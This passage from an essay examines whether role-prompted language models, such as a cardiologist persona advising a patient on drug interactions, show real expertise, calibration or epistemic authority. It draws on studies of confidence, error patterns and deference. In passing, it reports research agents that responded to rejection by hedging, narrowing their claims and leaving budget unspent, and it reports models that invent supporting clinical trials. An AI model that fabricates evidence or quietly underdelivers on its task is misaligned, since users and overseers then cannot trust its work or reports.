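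Keeling and Street defend the literal reading against the possible objection that researchers only want a useful number and don't care what produces it. They reply that many of these researchers say they want models to be honest about their own internal states. Some researchers also warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, and they would have no reason to warn of this if they only wanted a calibrated number.

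A model prompted to act as a cardiologist may state the confidence a cardiologist would express about that kind of question. If cardiologists are usually right about common drug combinations and express high confidence about them, the model's stated confidence could be well calibrated on those questions without depending on the model's knowledge. It would be poorly calibrated where the model's knowledge differs from a cardiologist's, for example on a drug that every cardiologist knows but that rarely appears in the training text.

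Keeling and Street give little weight to models' statements about whether they have credences, or degrees of belief, because training makes models imitate human language. A better argument is that credences might best explain some of the models' abilities. Researchers have trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information might not take the form of a belief, or might not come in degrees.

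Their doubts about measurement apply to all three signals. A stated percentage is a random draw, so the patient might read 95% now and 80% if she regenerates the reply. Repeating the question reduces this problem but introduces another, because the spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. If xₖ is the network's raw score for token k, and T is the temperature, then the probability of that token is:

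pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Suppose the model can reply only "safe" or "unsafe", and at a temperature of 1 it replies "unsafe" 75% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it would do so 90% of the time, and at 2 about 63% of the time, although what it has learned about the drugs stays the same. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all possible tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies should reveal a credence. Token probabilities also belong to words rather than claims, so "unsafe", "dangerous" and "avoid" would have separate probabilities even though they all express the same warning.

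*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers another reason to doubt that a model's stated confidence reflects a degree of belief. It had models rate their confidence in an answer and in ten rival answers they had generated themselves. If only one answer can be right, these ratings should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were higher on questions that the models got wrong, which suggests that an uncertain model tends to endorse whatever answer it is asked to rate. People's degrees of belief don't always add up properly either, so this doesn't prove that models lack them.

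Kumaran and colleagues partly answer Keeling and Street, who take a credence to be a state that helps to explain behaviour. Besides their experiment with GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it towards high confidence lowered the share of questions it declined to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised it to 66.5%. But they found the direction by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with cases in which it hardly did, so the effect on how often it declined is unsurprising. The direction might represent a readiness to answer more than a belief about being right. The GPT-4o result is better evidence on this point, because the researchers measured the model's confidence before it had the option of declining.

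The patient can use the number without settling this, provided that someone has tested it. Keeling and Street's doubts matter more for the claim that "the cardiologist is 95% sure". Treating the persona's number as a report of what the underlying model believes assumes both that the model has a credence and that the role lets the model report it accurately.

### What calibration adds to a claim of expertise

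Someone can be well calibrated without being an expert. Suppose a man who knows no pharmacology guesses at random on questions with four options and always states 25% confidence. Over many questions he will be right about a quarter of the time, so his ECE will be close to zero and his Brier score will be about 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. That is better than the model's score in either role, where it answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, and better than the 0.21 it would get by always stating 70%. The Brier score here measures how well someone predicts whether his own answers are right, which is easier for someone who is usually wrong than for someone who is right 70% of the time.

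Poor calibration doesn't rule out expertise either. Xu and colleagues list medicine among the fields where human overconfidence does harm. A cardiologist who is right about 90% of her diagnoses and claims to be 99% sure of each has an ECE of 0.09. She is worse calibrated than the guesser, but she is still the better person to consult about chest pain. Her overconfidence is a fault because it may stop her from ordering a test or asking a colleague, but she still has her medical knowledge.

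Discrimination is more closely connected with expertise, because a source needs some information about individual questions to know which of its answers are doubtful. A pharmacist who answers at once about clarithromycin but looks up a rarely used drug shows that she knows the limits of her knowledge. A model might imitate this by lowering its confidence whenever a drug's name is unusual. A tester could check for this by including rare drugs with well-documented interactions and common drugs with obscure interactions. If the model's confidence still follows its accuracy, that confidence probably depends on more than the drug's name.

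So calibration and discrimination can support the claim that a source's expressed confidence shows users when to rely on its answers, which goes beyond a claim of competence. This matters to the patient, who can't judge the pharmacology but can phone her pharmacist if the chatbot's answer expresses uncertainty. A high score on drug interaction questions doesn't establish this claim, so it needs separate evidence.

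If confidence rises with the job title while accuracy stays the same, that is evidence against this further claim. In the worked example, the expert could give the patient a warning with 95% confidence, and the layperson could give her the same warning with 60%. At most one of these numbers could match the model's accuracy, and in fact neither does. She could raise the number by typing a more impressive title, without learning anything more about simvastatin. She therefore shouldn't count the persona's "I'm 95% sure" as a further reason to believe the warning, though this doesn't reflect badly on the model's competence, which is the same in both roles.

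Differences in confidence within a single role might still be useful. If the cardiologist persona is right more often when it states 95% confidence than when it states 80%, the lower number is a reason to check the answer, even if both numbers are too high. An operator such as a hospital could also correct the numbers by testing the persona on several hundred questions with known answers and recording how often it was right at each level of confidence. If its answers at 95% were right 70% of the time, the website could display 70%. This would improve calibration but not discrimination, because the answers would stay in the same order of confidence. The correction would hold only for the same model and role prompt, and for questions similar to those in the test. The patient would then be relying on the hospital's test results rather than on the confidence the persona states.

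## What the errors show about expertise

An accuracy score counts a source's errors without describing them. Two sources can each answer 90% of questions about drug interactions correctly and still deserve different descriptions, because one is wrong only about rare drugs and the other is sometimes wrong about a common drug such as simvastatin. Errors also differ in how far they are from the right answer, whether they recur when someone rewords the question, how much harm they do and how easily a user can spot them. Sources also differ in whether they say when a question is beyond them or answer it anyway.

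### Two advisers with the same score

Suppose two advisers each score 90% on a test of 1,000 questions about drug interactions, 850 on common combinations and 150 on rare, difficult ones. Adviser A answers every common question correctly but only 50 of the difficult ones. Adviser B answers every difficult question correctly but misses 100 of the common ones, in no pattern that anyone can find.

A and B score the same only on this mix of questions. If 99% of patients' questions concern common combinations, A will be right about 99.3% of the time and B about 88.4%. In a hospital unit that sees only the difficult cases, A would be right a third of the time and B every time.

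A checker can also improve A's accuracy more than B's. A pharmacist with time to check 150 of the 1,000 answers can check A's answers to the difficult questions and correct all 100 mistakes, which raises A's accuracy to 100%. With B, she can only pick common questions at random, and she would find about 18 mistakes, which raises B's accuracy to 91.8%.

A is easy to describe as competent on common combinations but not on difficult ones. B is harder to describe, because a person who could solve every difficult case would rarely fail on routine ones except through tiredness or haste. If B's mistakes fall on different common questions each time, the patient could ask five times and take the majority answer. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, this would cut B's error rate on common questions from about 12% to 1.4%. If B always misses the same 100 common questions, asking again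 won't help, and B has gaps in its knowledge where nobody would expect them.

### Failures on easy questions

Older language models had some of B's pattern. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as revising a schedule. The models did worse on questions that people find harder, but on most tasks they made mistakes at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired each question with a strictly harder one. GPT-4 had the best consistency score, 92.2%, but it still solved some hard questions and missed the easier questions paired with them.

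Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, and some newer results look more like A's. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that in simulated office tasks, weak models failed at basics such as putting a search term in the right field. The strongest models had largely mastered these basics and failed mostly on tasks that required common sense about the context.

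Even when errors increase with difficulty, success on easy questions can be a poor predictor of success on hard ones. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) gave people and models puzzles in which later steps depend on earlier ones. At the lowest difficulty, people solved 98.3% of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.0%. At the highest, people solved 80.0%, Gemini 13.3% and Claude 60.0%. Testing the two models only on the easiest puzzles would not have shown how much they differ on the hardest.

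Other recent tests found failures that people would not expect. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in five categories and 40% in two others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The test has only 85 items, and failing to count regions is weak evidence about a model's knowledge of pharmacology. But the results show that models can do very badly on tasks that people find easy.

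A pharmacist who checks only the answers to questions that the model rates as hard may miss errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant detail to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by the most on problems that the models had rated as easy. Some of this pattern could be a floor effect, since a model can't lose marks on a problem it already fails. Consistent with that, the average loss rose to 21 points when the analysis left out problems that a model solved less than half the time. In any case, the ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise barely tracked which ones the models got right.

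### Near misses, wrong methods and inventions

A model that tells the patient to pause her simvastatin but names the wrong liver enzyme has made a small error, which is compatible with a good grasp of the subject. A model that warns her about clarithromycin because "antibiotics and statins don't mix" has given good advice for a bad reason, and the same reasoning will give the wrong answer when another patient asks about azithromycin. Such reasoning is stronger evidence against competence than many wrong answers would be, because it casts doubt on the model's correct answers too. A third kind of error is fabrication, as when a model supports its warning with a clinical trial that never took place.

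*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the best models often had the right idea for a proof but failed to write a fully correct one. Such a model would satisfy a mathematician who wanted an idea but not one who needed a finished proof.

The harm an answer can do depends little on how close it is to being right. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and advice that is correct except that it gives the dose as daily can kill. Suppose one model tells patients to call their pharmacist about 100 harmless drug combinations, and another calls 100 dangerous combinations safe. The two have the same accuracy, but the first model's errors only waste some time on the phone. The models might differ only in how cautious their thresholds are, as with the emergency physician role, but a hospital could reasonably use the first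 and reject the second.

Harm also depends on whether anyone notices the error. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, they reliably caught mistakes only in easy additions and many anagrams, where checking takes little effort. Newer models can make errors that are just as hard to see. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes a task that required an exact chain of co-authors linking researchers. Claude Opus 4.7 returned a plausible but wrong chain.

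Some errors even come from knowing a subject well. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions with an essential part missing. One was a definition of demand paging, in which a computer loads parts of a program into memory only when the program needs them. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the incomplete definition, supplying the missing condition in its written reasoning. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. People who know a text too well overlook its misprints for much the same reason. A model like this may be competent to explain a term but still be a bad choice for proofreading a drug leaflet.

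A source that knows the limits of its competence can keep many of these errors from reaching anyone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on where people still outperform AI, says that human experts typically know these limits in a way that current models do not. In older models, Zhou and colleagues found that early versions often gave no usable answer, while later ones gave a plausible wrong answer instead. The models also did not decline more often as questions got harder. An expert role is unlikely to fix this, since the refusals it causes depend on the job title rather than on what the model knows.

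### Errors that come back

A patient who doubts an answer can ask again, reword the question or try another chatbot. These checks catch only errors that change from one attempt to the next.

Many language models perform inconsistently when a prompt is slightly reworded or a task is repeated. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires success across near-identical versions of a prompt. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the ordinary measure and 88.0% on the stricter one, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed outright on another, so a tester who ran the task once might have ranked them among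 the best.

If an error disappears when someone rewords the question, the model seems to have the relevant knowledge but not always use it. Irrelevant details about a persona can lower a score in a similar way. Errors that persist after rewording, like those that persist in Shanahan and colleagues' regeneration test, are more serious gaps in competence, and asking again makes them look more credible.

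Asking a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

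Random choice is a low baseline, since students who get an exam question wrong also tend to choose the most tempting wrong option. If some of the official answers are wrong, good models will also appear to share mistakes. But for someone seeking a second opinion, it matters only that the errors coincide, not why.

Newer studies also find that different models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Weaker models outvoting the best one could explain part of the shortfall, but 15 models that were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors would reach the right answer by majority more than 99% of the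 time. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models got nearly everything right, but that different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

When models share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is true. Shared errors don't by themselves make any one model less accurate than its score, but they can distort the score when another model does the grading. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, they overstated the accuracy of the weaker ones, because mistakes those models shared with the grading model were marked correct. A hospital that wants to know how often its cardiologist persona is wrong should therefore have pharmacists mark a sample of the answers.

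### From one success to a whole domain

When a pharmacist correctly explains why clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin, the patient can reasonably expect him to know about itraconazole as well. Her inference depends on the fact that people's abilities cluster. Someone who can explain one interaction has usually taken courses that covered the others, learned the easy material first and passed an exam on all of it.

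Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal account of why short tests work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that sorts possible definitions and examples into valid and invalid ones, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, a keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that:

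if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a language model may have an interpretation outside F_h that gives correct answers to every question in S and wrong answers to others. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They say that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people can have the same interpretations. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that every wrong interpretation a model can have fails at least one keystone question.

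"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they then had to classify examples, produce one, and edit one. They got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong (reported as a failure rate of 0.55, where 1 means guessing) and failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't.

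Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people, and people may show some of the same gap between explaining a concept and applying it. They rely instead on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The figures also show that models define nearly every concept correctly, so a correct definition does little to distinguish the concepts they can use from those they can't.

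The gap still appears in some newer work, but its size varies. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that can say what a character in a story knows can also predict or judge what the character does. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On another, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and suitable interventions recovered some of the lost accuracy. A tester therefore needs to check separately whether a model that can explain an interaction can also apply that knowledge.

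People still use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will get another right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks. They trained a small language model to predict the judgements and compared its predictions with the results of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when unexpected failures and unexpected successes counted equally. It matched them worst when failures counted 99 times as much, though the eight scores were very close, from 0.379 to 0.392. In one misleading case, Llama 2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

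Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can give its user more wrong answers. One model can do only arithmetic, and its user asks it only arithmetic questions. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and its user assumes that it can do all three. If the second user asks about each equally often, a third of the answers are wrong, while the first user gets no wrong answers. A prompt that makes a model call itself a cardiologist could encourage people to generalise even further, since the abilities that make up a profession go together in people. That remains to be tested, because the people in the survey didn't see expert roles.

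The same problem can arise within a single job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers, one on personas in language models and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further computing credits to find an answer and write a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

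The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in any revision round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had much the same problems.

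Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and the original researchers had spent months on their questions. The split between engineering and judgement also occurs in people, since many good research engineers have never chosen a research question. But an employer can usually tell from a person's job title and career which of the two to expect. The prompt "You are an AI researcher" covers both, and Kirgis and colleagues' results support calling the agents competent only in engineering.

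### Whether odd errors matter if there are fewer of them

One could reply that this holds models to an unfair standard, since human experts make strange mistakes too. A pharmacist may confuse two drugs with similar names, and a surgeon may operate on the wrong knee. If a model makes fewer mistakes than a pharmacist, patients are better off with the model, however strange its mistakes look. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that failing a task that people can do would show that a model lacks the underlying capability only if capabilities were all or nothing.

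The reply is right about competence, because the strangeness of a model's errors doesn't lower its measured success rate. A model that gives correct advice on 99% of common drug combinations is competent at that task, even if its errors puzzle everyone and it can't count the regions in a picture.

But the comparison should count the errors that reach patients, and existing safeguards are suited to catching human errors. Suppose a pharmacist makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and a colleague who knows what to look for catches 80% of them, so six get through. A model makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, but the colleague catches just 30% of them because they are in unexpected places, so seven get through. The model is more accurate, but slightly more of its mistakes reach patients. Better checks could reverse this, for example by sampling routine answers as well as difficult ones.

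A model's errors can also affect more people, because a model with a stable false belief about one drug combination will give the same bad advice to everyone who asks, whereas different pharmacists tend to make different mistakes. A model's higher success rate has to be measured on questions like the ones it will face. A pharmacist's test results generalize somewhat beyond the questions tested because human abilities tend to cluster, but a model's unfamiliar errors are evidence that its results may not generalize as far.

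### How narrow an attribution should be

A defensible claim is that this version of the model, with this role prompt and this database, gives correct advice about common pairs of drugs when the patient names both. This is narrower than claiming "a cardiologist's competence" and broader than claiming one correct answer. It specifies the task, the conditions and the version because the evidence shows that success can change with each of them.

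A claim of expertise should cover as broad a task as the test results allow. If a model does equally well on antibiotics, antifungals and heart drugs, one claim can cover all three. If it fails on antifungals, the claim has to exclude them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) suggests another way to divide up tasks. It rates each question's demands on 18 scales, estimates a model's abilities on the same scales, and uses the demand ratings to predict success on new questions and benchmarks. For drug questions, a boundary such as "no more than three drugs at once" might predict errors better than a list of drug classes.

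Narrow claims need more testing. A model that gave dangerous advice 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without giving any. A hospital therefore needs about 300 answers, none of them dangerous, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. To establish this separately for 20 classes of drug, it would need about 6,000, not counting any retesting for a new model or role prompt.

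The table lists findings that would defeat a particular claim about the cardiologist persona's answers, and what could still be true.

| Finding | Claim it defeats | Claim that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Errors concentrate on rare drugs | Competence in drug interactions generally | Competence in common interactions |
| The advice stays the same when a safe drug replaces a dangerous one | Competence in judging the interaction | Command of the register |
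| The model explains interactions correctly but misses them in patients' stories | Competence in advising patients | Competence in explaining pharmacology |
| The answer changes when a patient rewords the question | Reliable competence in ordinary use | An ability that appears under some prompts |
| Other models give the same wrong answers | That agreement among models confirms an answer | The model's own measured accuracy |
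| The model answers as readily where it is usually wrong | That users can rely on it to flag doubtful cases | Competence on the questions it usually gets right |
| Errors are few but often dangerous | Fitness to advise patients without a check | High average accuracy |

A single error rarely disproves a claimed success rate, since 90% accuracy allows for one mistake in ten. It can do so if it shows that a bad method produced the correct answers, as when the model warns against azithromycin merely because it is an antibiotic.

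## When a user should defer to a role-prompted model

Suppose a hospital has shown that its cardiologist chatbot gives correct advice about common pairs of drugs when the patient names both. Whether a patient should believe its answer also depends on what she already knows and whom else she could ask.

### Authority over a particular person

The philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority includes this dependence on the listener. As Lange quotes it, A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and relative to an epistemic goal G, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help her reach G in D, and A has this ability because it is in a substantially better epistemic position in D than she is.

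Authority is relative to a particular person, while expertise, as in Goldman's definition, depends on comparison with a community and on an absolute threshold. A second-year pharmacy student can therefore be an authority for a patient without being an expert. An eminent cardiologist is an expert but not an authority for an equally eminent colleague. Suppose a patient correctly answers 60% of questions about common drug pairs, a chatbot 90% and the hospital's pharmacist 97%. The chatbot may then be an authority for the patient but not for the pharmacist.

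*Four Questions about Expertise and Epistemic Authority*, by Jonghyeon Kim and Nathan Ballantyne (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective), describes the usual argument that laypeople have good reason to treat experts as authorities because experts are by definition more reliable in their field. But laypeople differ widely in how much they know. Someone who has lived with a rare disease for twenty years may know its drugs better than a chatbot that outperforms most people on drugs for common diseases.

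The goal G matters too. If the patient only wants to know whether she can take both tablets, "No, call your pharmacist" may give her all she needs. If she wants to understand her medicines well enough to ask sensible questions next time, a source that gives only correct one-line answers isn't much of an authority for her.

Under Jäger's definition, a source can be an authority for S even if S has no good grounds for treating it as one, because S's belief about the source has to be true but doesn't have to be justified. A patient who trusts the persona because it claims to be board-certified may meet this condition by luck, if the chatbot happens to be good. Good grounds are difficult to find. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge.

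### Whether an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

If the patient does have good grounds, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. On the preemption view, she should set it aside. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, traces this view to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority and to Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to belief. For Zagzebski, an authority's word is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons. In her example, a driver at a red light who accepts the law's authority doesn't weigh the law against her hurry or the cost of a ticket. She still has those reasons, but they play no part in her decision to stop.

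Zagzebski thinks a person may treat a source this way if she conscientiously judges that believing the source is more likely to get her to the truth than working the question out herself. (She also accepts a second justification, that the resulting belief is more likely to survive the person's own careful reflection.)

The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. Suppose the patient is right 60% of the time and the source 90%. If she always follows the source, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows her own view on a random fifth of questions and the source on the rest, she will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of the time. The table also gives the results for a source that is right only half the time.

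| What the user does | Source right 90% of the time | Source right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows her own view | 60% | 60% |
| Follows her own view on a random fifth of questions | 84% | 52% |
| Always follows the source | 90% | 50% |

In the last column, she does ten percentage points worse if she defers completely. The same chatbot could belong in the middle column for common drugs and in the last column for obscure combinations, and it might sound equally sure about both.

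Zagzebski also cites experiments in which subjects predicted whether a light would flash green or red. If green comes up 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only 75% of the time, so they are right about 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Raz and Zagzebski conclude that once we identify an expert, we should always follow that expert.

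Lackey replies that the argument doesn't support replacing one's reasons. A person who keeps all her own reasons but always lets the expert's word outweigh them will also be right 75% of the time in the experiment, or 90% in the example. Lackey adds that following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong would be better than always following the expert.

Whether Lackey's policy helps depends on how well the patient can recognise the source's mistakes. Suppose she asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the source gets 900 right. She overrules it on 50 of them because she has noticed something specific, such as an answer about the wrong drug. If she is right on 40 of the 50, her total rises to 930. If she is right on only 15, it falls to 880. She gains only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules the source. Merely disagreeing with it is not enough reason to overrule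 it, because if her mistakes are independent of the source's, she will be right in only one in seven of their disagreements. "Except when one knows" is therefore good advice, but it may be hard to follow because people who are wrongly certain also think they know.

### Weighing the source's word with other evidence

Lackey defends a total-evidence view, on which a person bases her belief on all her evidence, including an authority's word. The same figures show how this differs from preemption. Assume that each question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that the patient's mistakes are independent of the source's. When the patient and the source agree, the odds that they are right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.6/0.4) = 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. When they disagree, the odds that the source is right are 9/1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 86%.

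In both cases, the patient should accept the source's answer, as preemption recommends. But if she set her own opinion aside, she would be 90% confident every time, whereas if she weighed it, she would know that the source is more likely to be wrong when she disagrees with it. If she has time for only a few calls to the pharmacist, she should use them to check those answers.

The advantage depends on weighing well, which people may fail to do. Lackey considers someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighs the colleague's word against her own beliefs, the prejudice that distorts those beliefs may also distort the weighing. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that a person who keeps reflecting after receiving moral advice may rationalise it away. A patient who dislikes changing her routine could similarly dismiss a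 warning about simvastatin by recalling a neighbour who took both drugs without harm. Preemption would protect her from this, provided she had chosen a reliable source.

If a user has chosen a bad authority, preemption makes it harder for her to find out. Zagzebski allows that an outrageous claim can defeat a person's belief that the speaker is an authority, as when a physician tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey asks how the claim could strike her as outrageous if she has set aside everything else she knows about pills. She seems to have to weigh the instruction against her own knowledge, which preemption rules out. Lackey adds that preemption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and that a person who eventually rejects her authority may find that she never gathered any evidence of her own.

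A defender of preemption could let a person use her background knowledge to decide whether a source is still an authority, but not to second-guess its individual answers. This would work for the 4,000 pills, but it would help less with a chatbot that is right about antibiotics and wrong about antifungals, because the patient would need to stop trusting some of its answers but not others.

Neither view protects a patient who overestimates the source. If the source is right half the time and she thinks it is right 90% of the time, both weighing and preemption will lead her to accept its answer and lose the same ten points.

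Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers rather than authorities. Jurors, for example, hear expert witnesses from both sides and reach their own verdict. An adviser should give reasons, listen to the person's concerns and answer challenges. Lackey illustrates the last requirement with Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a competent colleague's passing remark. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is correct, but she hasn't seen the test results and couldn't answer the patient's questions. Lackey concludes that she isn't in a position to assert the diagnosis as an expert.

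Matilda can admit that she hasn't seen the scan, while a model may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The chatbot may still look like the better adviser because it always has an answer to a follow-up question. Lackey also suggests that laypeople who can't tell which expert is more reliable can at least tell which one explains clearly and listens with an open mind, though Lackey still requires an adviser to be reliable. With people, these qualities may be reasonable additional criteria for choosing among qualified candidates. But a user can get both from a language model by asking for them in the prompt, so a patient who chose her chatbot by these criteria could easily choose an unreliable one.

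### Whether an AI system can be an authority at all

The arithmetic does not depend on what kind of thing the source is, but many philosophers think an authority must know or understand a subject. Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether this requirement excludes language models. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, Rico Hauswald argues for revising the concept of authority to admit them. Mizrahi describes and rejects Hauswald's position in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*.

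Hauswald starts from an argument that language models can't be authorities. Its premises are that an authority knows or understands much more about a domain than a novice does, that knowledge and understanding require mental states such as belief, and that language models have no mental states. Yet Hauswald finds several structural similarities between how users depend on models and how novices depend on human authorities. He thinks one can resolve this conflict by denying that models are authorities, granting that they have mental states, or changing the account of authority.

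Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, a user defers to a model when she treats its outputs as strong enough indicators of the truth to adopt the beliefs they suggest. The outputs are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to whether the propositions are true. Lange makes the same choice, reasoning that AI systems intuitively already serve as epistemic authorities, which counts against accounts of authority that require beliefs.

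Lange's reason is weak by itself, since people have also treated horoscopes as authorities. The track-record argument supports the revision better. If a patient gains 30 points of accuracy by following a source, she gains them whether or not the source has beliefs. The revision may also make an encyclopaedia of drug interactions an authority, though it isn't an expert. That seems acceptable, because a patient who looks up her two drugs in a good encyclopaedia should believe what she reads.

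Mizrahi objects, first, that if language models are "bullshit machines", a charge based on their indifference to truth, they don't deserve the epistemic respect owed to an authority. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, raises a good question, since Hauswald's account requires only a reliable relation between outputs and truth, which a source indifferent to truth could have.

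Two other responses dispute the label. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models can bullshit, meaning that they can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that appropriate guardrails can prevent this. By this standard, a chatbot may avoid bullshitting if it checks its draft against a drug database before replying. A role prompt that only says "You are a cardiologist" adds no such check. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes judging bullshit by the quality of a model's outputs instead of its attitude to the truth. This makes the charge easier for researchers to test, but it doesn't help the patient much, since she is asking the chatbot because she can't judge the quality of the answer herself.

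Mizrahi's second objection is that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable for their outputs. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue for a related claim, that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

Jäger's definition mentions being better placed, which is different from being answerable. An anonymous expert who posts correct advice and then disappears is unaccountable, but someone with good evidence of the expert's reliability could still reasonably believe the advice. Accountability still matters because people who have to answer for their mistakes tend to take more care. Where nobody is accountable, the patient loses this reason to expect care and needs more evidence from tests. A hospital could also meet Sparrow and colleagues' condition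 by accepting responsibility for its chatbot. Mizrahi's objection is therefore more convincing as a reason to deny models respect than as a reason never to believe them.

Some of the resistance may come from the idea that authority creates obligations. *Experts or Authorities?* warns that attributing expertise and authority to AI systems would suggest that people have an epistemic obligation to rely on a highly accurate system. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what positive duties people might have towards those who know more than they do if preemption is wrong. One modest answer is that the patient shouldn't ignore a credible warning. She can meet that duty by calling the pharmacist, even if she doesn't yet believe the warning.

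The user needs less evidence to act on a warning than on a reassurance, because a needless call would do her little harm, while a false reassurance could injure her. A source that is right 90% of the time could be reliable enough to justify making a call but not skipping one.

### Lange's four reasons to withhold deference

Lange accepts that some AI systems can be authorities but rejects preemption for them. An impressive record may make users assume that a system has already considered their own reasons. For instance, a patient may assume that the cardiologist persona has allowed for her kidney disease, even though she never mentioned it. Lange also worries about a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an opaque verdict, because she gives up her reasons without getting any others.

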